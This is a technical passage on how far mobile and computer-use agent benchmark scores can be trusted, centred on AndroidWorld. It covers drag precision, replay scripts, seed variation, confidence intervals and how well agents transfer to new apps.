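Larger models also do poorly on these controls. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 2,910 short web tasks. The models averaged below 60% on sliders, lists that users reorder by dragging, and the bars that divide two panes, all of which take people one or two steps. Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4% of all the tasks from screenshots alone.

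### Why AndroidWorld scores are still high

Bout and colleagues count 96 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks as needing at least one drag. That seems to conflict with scores above 90% on the same benchmark. If every one of those drags were as hard as the ones in DragOn, and an agent had one attempt at each, an agent as accurate as Claude Opus 4.7 could complete at most

$$\frac{20+0.277\times 96}{116}\approx 40\%$$

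of the tasks, even if it did everything else perfectly.

Most of the 96 drags are far easier than that. Bout and colleagues note that launching an app from the home screen typically takes an upward swipe to open the app drawer. A swipe from the lower part of the screen to the middle opens it even if it ends 300 pixels higher or lower, or drifts 100 pixels to the side. Scrolling through a list needs similarly little precision. If the swipe falls short, the agent can see that and swipe again, which DragOn doesn't allow.

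Agents can open apps by name with AndroidWorld's own commands, without using the app drawer. The figure of 96 therefore applies only to agents that start apps as a person would.

A few tasks need more care, such as drawing in a browser or placing markers on a map. The benchmark includes three browser tasks and three map tasks, so an agent that failed all six could still score 94.8%. Coarse swipes have to work reliably because some tasks need many of them. In a task that involves adding several recipes, scrolls made up 41.9% of the steps taken by the model that Wang and colleagues trained.

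AndroidWorld's brightness slider shows how much the required accuracy matters. One task is to turn the brightness down to the minimum, and Bout and colleagues show an agent doing it with a drag that ends 5% of the way across the screen. If the screen is 1080 pixels wide and the slider runs from pixel 90 to pixel 990, with values from 0 to 100, each point on the scale is 9 pixels wide. The drag ends at pixel 54, which is 36 pixels past the end of the slider, but it still sets the minimum because the slider stops at zero.

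Now suppose the agent's finger lands a little off target, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 20 pixels. The chance of landing within t pixels of the target on either side is

$$P = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the minimum, only an error in one direction matters, so the chance is Φ(36/20).

| Instruction | Room for error | Chance of success |
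|---|---|---|
| Set it to the minimum | 36 pixels on one side, unlimited on the other | 96% |
| Set it to 78, give or take 5 | 45 pixels either way | 98% |
| Set it to 78, give or take 2 | 18 pixels either way | 63% |
| Set it to exactly 78 | 4.5 pixels either way | 18% |

The agent's aim is the same in every row.

Benchmarks differ just as widely in what they accept as correct. *FineState-Bench* (2026) includes the instruction to move a volume slider from 45.2% to 77.7%. If the imaginary slider above were used for this task, SwipeBench's tolerance of 238 pixels would accept any final value from about 51 up to 100. The phone test in *SecAgent* (2026) counts a swipe as correct if its direction matches, so it would accept any drag to the right. DragOn's 10-pixel target box for sliders would accept only 77.1 to 78.3. *FineState-Bench* requires the exact value, and the models it tested found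 controls more often than they set them correctly. The gap was among the widest for sliders, knobs and seek bars.

On a real slider, an agent that plans each drag from one picture can still correct itself, because it sees the new value after it lets go. If each drag has an 18% chance of landing on exactly 78, the agent would need between five and six drags on average. That is slow but harmless for screen brightness. Correcting with another drag doesn't work for the slingshot in Apple Flinger, which fires as soon as the finger lifts.

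## What a benchmark score shows about general ability

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 AndroidWorld's public leaderboard listed five systems that had completed all 116 tasks in a single run. A score of 100% doesn't show whether an agent succeeded because it can operate phones in general or because its developers have had a lot of practice with these particular tasks.

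### Three meanings of "general"

The word "general" has at least three meanings in this field, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

A *common interface* lets an agent attempt every task through the same observations and actions. AndroidEnv provides one, as OpenAI's Universe did before it. Having a common interface is a feature of the test, and no score can confirm or refute it, because an agent that taps at random uses the same interface as a good one.

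A *reusable algorithm* can learn many tasks without being redesigned, but researchers train a new agent for each task. DeepMind's 2021 scores on six phone games came from agents trained this way. Most of the algorithms produced an agent that could play Catch, but none of those agents was tested on another game.

A *transferable agent* is a single trained agent that can do tasks it hasn't practised, which is what people want from a phone assistant. Using the same model for all 116 AndroidWorld tasks doesn't show that a language-model agent is transferable, because the model may have practised those tasks. According to the leaderboard, the models behind AGI-0, one of the five systems at 100%, were trained on AndroidWorld tasks. AGI-0's score therefore mainly shows that its developers found a good way to teach those tasks.

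New tasks can also be new to different degrees:

| Result | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|
| The same taps and swipes work in a newly added app | Common interface |
| One algorithm learns several games, with a separate agent for each | Reusable algorithm |
| One agent completes practised tasks with new names and dates | Transfer to new instances |
| One agent completes new tasks in apps it has practised on | Transfer to new tasks |
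| One agent completes tasks in apps it hasn't used before | Transfer to new apps |

Comanici and colleagues' 2022 agent doesn't fit neatly into one row because its gesture network worked in every game without further training, but the levels that chose the gestures had to learn each game from scratch.

### A script that never looks at the screen

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (May 2026) tested how high a benchmark score can get without any transfer in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They let a strong model attempt each task and saved the actions from one successful attempt. A script of about one megabyte then repeated the saved taps and keystrokes in the same order, without receiving any picture of the screen.

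| Benchmark | Model that the script copied | Model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The MobileWorld scores cover 96 of its 201 tasks. The team left out the others because they needed outside services, ran unreliably or were broken, so these scores aren't comparable with those for the whole benchmark.

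On OSWorld and MobileWorld, every attempt at a task starts from the same state, so taps that worked once usually work again. DigiWorld, which the same team built, changes an app's data, appearance and starting screen between attempts, so a saved tap lands on the wrong thing. The script still completed a few simple DigiWorld tasks, such as opening the contacts list or logging out, because the buttons for those tasks are always in the same place.

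The experiment shows that a script can get a high MobileWorld score without looking at the screen. It doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro had memorised the benchmark, because the model chose its actions by looking at the screen and the script then copied them. The script's high score matters when developers train a model on attempts at the benchmark, or on data that happens to include them, because the model may then learn something close to the script.

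### Why the script does so well

Suppose a task always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same effects. The model completes the task with probability p on each independent attempt. The researchers let it try k times and save one successful attempt, if there is one.

1. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p.
2. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k.
3. The researchers therefore have a successful attempt to save with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.
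4. If they have one, replaying it starts from the same state, passes through the same screens and ends in success. If they don't, the script has nothing to replay and fails.

The script's expected success is therefore

$$P(\text{script succeeds})=1-(1-p)^k$$

If the model succeeds 30% of the time and has five attempts, the script succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With 13 attempts, the probability is above 99%. If the model has some chance at every task, enough attempts will bring the script's success rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

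This is also the formula for pass@k, so on a benchmark whose tasks never change, a script that can't see the screen can be expected to score pass@k. D'Oro and colleagues also object to using pass@k on phones. Researchers introduced it for models that write code, where they can generate several programs, test them all and discard the failures, but a failed attempt on a phone may already have sent a message to the wrong person.

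On MobileWorld, the script gained much less than in the example. If Gemini 3 Pro had a 32.7% chance of solving each task, two attempts at each would have been enough to raise the script's score to about 55%. The script scored 41.5%, probably because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and extra attempts help only with the tasks in between.

### DigiWorld and its five principles

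DigiWorld consists of 15 Android apps that the Meta team built for it, including apps for email, banking, food delivery and booking flights. It has 387 task templates, such as "Send $<amount> to <recipient>", and over 4,300 tasks made from them. Each app has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens. Combined with the tasks, these give about 4.3 million variations, of which the team says it has verified over 3.2 million.

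Some of the many combinations would be impossible or pointless, so software checks them before any agent takes the test. It drops any combination in which the user has too little money for the transfer. It also runs the success check on the starting state and drops the combination if the task already counts as done.

D'Oro and colleagues derive five principles for a sound test and rate existing benchmarks against them. They give AndroidWorld full marks on three:

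| Principle | What it requires | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged verification | Software checks success in the phone's or app's internal data | Yes |
| Realistic environments | Apps look and behave like real ones | Yes |
| Integrity-checked configurations | Automatic checks confirm that every variant is possible, consistent and not already done | Partly |
| Sandboxed execution | The test needs no outside services and resets completely | Yes |
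| Multifactorial variability | Several things vary independently, such as data and appearance | Partly |

AndroidWorld prepares the phone for each task, but nothing checks all the random variants in advance. It varies the names, dates and amounts in a task but not the look of the apps. MobileWorld gets the same ratings, except that it doesn't meet the last principle at all because its tasks are fixed.

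The team also measured how much each kind of variation affects a real model. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on a task moved up or down by an average of 16 points when only the theme changed, 14 when only the starting screen changed, 17 when only the data changed and 19 when only the task details changed. Much of this is probably luck, because a success rate based on a few attempts varies by chance. After correcting for that, the team estimates that success rates typically differ by about 5 points between variants of one task and by about 25 points between tasks in the same app. Variation that makes a blind script fail therefore seems to have a much smaller effect on a model that can see the screen.

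DigiWorld's developers wrote the five principles themselves and say that it meets all of them. Its apps are replicas, whereas AndroidWorld uses real ones.

### What a new seed does to an AndroidWorld score

Rawles and colleagues ran M3A with GPT-4 Turbo on three random seeds, which changed the names, dates and other details in the tasks. It scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. The highest and lowest scores differ by 6.9 points, or about eight of the 116 tasks. If the agent had an independent 29% chance of completing each task, the highest and lowest of three runs would differ by about 7 points on average through luck alone, so these scores don't show that the seed matters.

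Results on individual tasks are better evidence. The team had the agent attempt each of a few tasks 20 times with the same seed and 20 times with different seeds. With the same seed, the agent failed every task that involved adding or editing something and rarely managed to delete anything. With different seeds, it solved some of the same tasks fairly often. The difference was statistically significant for adding an expense and for editing a note. A researcher who had used only the fixed seed would have concluded that the agent couldn't do these tasks.

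Results also varied when the seed stayed the same, even with the model set to be as predictable as possible. On an older phone model with an older version of Android, the agent scored 28.4%, within the range of its scores across the three seeds.

Rawles and colleagues used a single seed, 30, for their main results. If a developer always tests with the same seed, AndroidWorld becomes a fixed benchmark, and a replay script could exploit it as one did MobileWorld. Changing the seed doesn't help on every task. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, found that 38 of the 116 templates can't produce distinct tasks. Favreau and colleagues count 24 tasks without fresh details in their own test. By these counts, between a fifth and a third of the benchmark is much the same under any seed.

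Favreau and colleagues tested their system, Minitap, on three seeds that they had chosen in advance and never used during development. These are its results next to those of an earlier version, which they ran on two other seeds:

| | Earlier version, 2 runs | Final version, 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 83.2% | 98.0% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 90.5% | 100% |
| Tasks solved every time | 75.9% | 94.0% |

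The last row is the most useful to someone who wants a task done reliably. The final version of Minitap did well on names and dates it hadn't seen, which is good evidence that it can handle new instances of the same tasks and hadn't simply memorized the answers. But the team had improved it over 27 rounds of work on the same 116 templates, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new tasks.

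### How precise is a score on 116 tasks?

Holo4-27B scored 85.1% on AndroidWorld. A different set of 116 similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score, and a confidence interval estimates how different. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.851 and n = 116, the interval is 0.840 ± 0.065, or about 77% to 90%. Two agents that score 82% and 88% on AndroidWorld may well be equally good.

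The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is inaccurate when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For an agent that completes all 116 tasks, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 96.8% to 100%.

Averaging several runs, as H Company did, evens out the luck in each run but doesn't make the set of tasks any larger.

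The real uncertainty is greater still, because both formulas treat the tasks as independent. Suppose ten tasks begin in the same calendar view. An agent that can't read that view fails all ten, so the ten results contain little more information than one. A standard correction divides the number of tasks by a factor that depends on m, the number of tasks per app, and ρ, the correlation between results within an app:

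$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

AndroidWorld has 5.8 tasks per app on average. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the 116 tasks would give about as much information as 59 independent tasks, and the interval for 85.1% would widen to 74–92%. More than half of the tasks come from four apps, so the true effect is probably larger than this average suggests.

D'Oro and colleagues simulated the problem with realistic numbers. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 17% of the time when they accounted only for chance variation between repeated attempts. Accounting for differences between variants of a task as well raised this to 56%. It reached 95% only when the calculation also treated the tasks as a sample from a larger set.

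### What it means to pass the human score

People completed 80.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks. The interval for Holo4-27B includes that figure, but the score of 98.0% on three new seeds is clearly above it. That doesn't mean the agent is better than people at using phones.

Rawles and colleagues had annotators carry out assigned tasks, working from the screen. Many of the apps are open-source and few people use them, so the annotators were probably learning them as they went. But Minitap's developers had studied every template and written general rules to fix the failures they found. Someone who had practised the same tasks for weeks would probably score well above 80%.

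Some human failures may also come from the wording of a task. One AndroidWorld task asks for the first calendar event after a certain time, and according to Favreau and colleagues, the agent can pass only if it counts an event that starts exactly at that time. Someone who takes "after" literally would fail. Minitap has a rule to include an item exactly at the limit unless the instruction contains the word "strictly". The rule is reasonable, and it also matches the checking software.

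The human figure is also uncertain. If it came from one attempt at each of the 116 tasks, its Wilson interval would run from about 72% to 86%.

People remain far ahead on some simpler tasks. They completed all 62 tasks in the usual subset of MobileMiniWoB++, the Android version of the small MiniWoB++ web tasks. Minitap's earlier version completed 70.2% of them and its final version about 78%. The developers had not used these tasks while building the system. A breakdown of the earlier version also shows how closely the design suits AndroidWorld. Dividing the work among five specialised language-model agents added 26.1 points on a set of 90 AndroidWorld tasks, but showed no gain on MobileMiniWoB++, where a single agent with the same tools scored 8 points higher than the five, a difference that could be due to chance.

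The human comparison doesn't account for time either. The earlier version of Minitap typically took about 4.7 minutes per task. M3A averaged 3.9 minutes in 2024, about three times as long as people, so people took a little over a minute.

### New instances, new tasks and new apps

Gu and colleagues turned AndroidWorld into a test of transfer by separating the tasks an agent trains on from those it faces later. They made three versions:

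| What is new in the test | Training tasks | Test tasks | Improvement from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the details, such as names | 1,149 | 234 | 26.1% |
| The task templates | 836 | 54 | 15.7% |
| The apps | 905 | 48 | 8.3% |

UI-TARS, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned from recorded examples of phone use, was trained further by reinforcement learning. The last column compares the result with models that had only learned from examples. The extra training helped less when the test was less like the training. However, the tests with new templates and new apps are small. The new-app test has 16 templates across five apps, and each template has three sets of details, for 48 attempts in total. At a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for 48 attempts is about 14 points either way, even if the attempts are independent, so the improvement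 of 8.3% could be due to chance.

A little practice in the new apps improved performance there by another 10.4%. People also need a few minutes to find things on a new phone, so it would be unfair to call an agent incapable because it improves with practice. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) studies agents that keep adapting in this way after they meet an unfamiliar app. Its results measure something different from tests that allow no practice, so the two sets of scores shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

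The choice of test tasks affects the result too. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) trained an agent on 26 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on others, some of them in four apps that were not in the training set. It first removed all the questions, and some of the tasks that a strong model could never do. Removing those tasks is sensible for comparing training methods, because an agent learns nothing from a task it always fails. But the remaining set is easier than AndroidWorld, and the score combines new tasks in familiar apps with tasks in new apps.

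The best evidence about new apps comes from *Same Tasks, Different Apps*. Of AnyAppBench's 100 task templates, 48 come from AndroidWorld and 52 are new. Agents attempt each one in AndroidWorld's own app and in competing apps, for 52 apps in total. These are some of the success rates:

| Agent | AndroidWorld's tasks, original apps | New tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld's tasks, new apps | New tasks, new apps |
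|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 79.0% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 66.6% | 41.8% | 47.8% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 23.2% | 28.6% | 19.1% |
| Average of 13 agents | 46.0% | 45.2% | 32.7% | 31.4% |

Average scores barely changed when the task was new but the app was original (46.0% against 45.2%), and fell about 13 points when the app was new. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29 points lower on AndroidWorld's tasks when only the app changed.

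UI Voyager-4B is the exception, losing 31 points on new tasks in the same apps. One would expect such a drop from a model trained closely on AndroidWorld's own tasks, although the researchers point out that most models' training data is unknown.

The drop in new apps may not be entirely due to unfamiliarity. Someone checked that each task was possible in each app, but a possible task can still be awkward, and the researchers deliberately chose apps with varied designs. The apps are "new" only in the sense that they aren't in AndroidWorld, so a model could have come across them in training.

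The researchers tested whether the agents lacked a plan by giving five of them a short list of steps for each task, written without reference to any particular app. The list raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of app, with a larger gain in the original apps than in the new ones, and lowered success by 3.5 points in the other five. The agents seem to have been able to work out roughly what to do, but not to find the right controls on an unfamiliar screen.

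Developers sometimes check whether their training tasks resemble the test. *OpenMobile-2* (2026) used a model that turns each instruction into a list of numbers, so that instructions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compared the training instructions with AndroidWorld tasks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Only 1.11% of the training instructions had a similarity above 0.7 with an AndroidWorld task, and none was above 0.9. The agent is therefore unlikely to have trained on copies of the test. But the check compares only instructions, so an agent could pass it even if all its training took place in the apps used in the test.

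### The same task on a phone that looks different

Real phones also differ in font size, colours and interruptions. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) repeated AndroidWorld's 116 tasks with 24 kinds of disturbance, one per attempt. Some disturbances changed how the screen looked, for example with larger text or a sideways display. Others inserted unexpected screens, such as advertisements and permission requests, or made the phone ignore or delay an action.

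All eight agents scored lower, by 13 to 36 points. They were open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and stronger models might cope better. Changes to the screen's appearance hurt the agents most consistently. The agents often tapped where a button would normally be, even after it had moved. This resembles the script's mistake, except that these agents received a picture of the new screen each time. It also fits the results of Gong and colleagues, whose small models did worst on a tablet held sideways.

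Ignored and delayed actions did the least harm, because an agent that sees no change usually tries again. The effect of unexpected screens varied most, from a loss of 2 points for one model to 30 for another. Some agents closed the advertisement and continued, while others interacted with it as if it were part of the task. Even after closing it, agents sometimes lost track of the task and failed ones they had completed without the interruption.

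### What the scores still show

AndroidWorld scores are still informative. Its success checks inspect the phone's stored data, so an agent can't earn a point for a new contact by claiming to have saved it. Most of its tasks change with the seed, which a blind script couldn't handle. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 79.0% on tasks that someone else wrote for the same apps, which suggests that its ability extends well beyond the original list.

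Training on AndroidWorld also seems to help elsewhere. *MobileForge* (2026) describes a training method that used only AndroidWorld's apps and improved several models on both AndroidWorld and MobileWorld. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on AndroidWorld completed between 52% and 73% of the tasks in each category of the desktop benchmark OSWorld, only slightly fewer than a model trained on OSWorld itself. Some of that ability must come from what the model learned before this training, but a model that had only learned where the buttons are in 20 phone apps would not do this well on a desktop.

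Agents usually score lower on other benchmarks than on AndroidWorld, and the AndroidWorld score doesn't show how much lower. *MobileRL* (2025) reports that the same model scored 80.2% on AndroidWorld and 53.6% on AndroidLab, which has 138 tasks in nine apps. Both were the best results at the time. According to Favreau and colleagues, GUI-Owl-1.5 scored 71.6% on AndroidWorld and 46.8% on MobileWorld.

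The order of the agents is more stable than their scores. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, the 13 agents can be ranked by their success on AndroidWorld's tasks in the original apps and again in the new apps. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 10}{13\times 168}\approx 0.97$$

A value of 1 would mean an identical order. Six of the 13 agents kept their rank and six moved by one place. Only UI Voyager-4B moved further, from fifth to seventh. These agents scored from 20.7% to 81.1% in the original apps, so most of the gaps between them were large. Agents that score between 95% and 100% on AndroidWorld differ by only a few tasks, and their order there is a poor guide to which would do best in an unfamiliar app.
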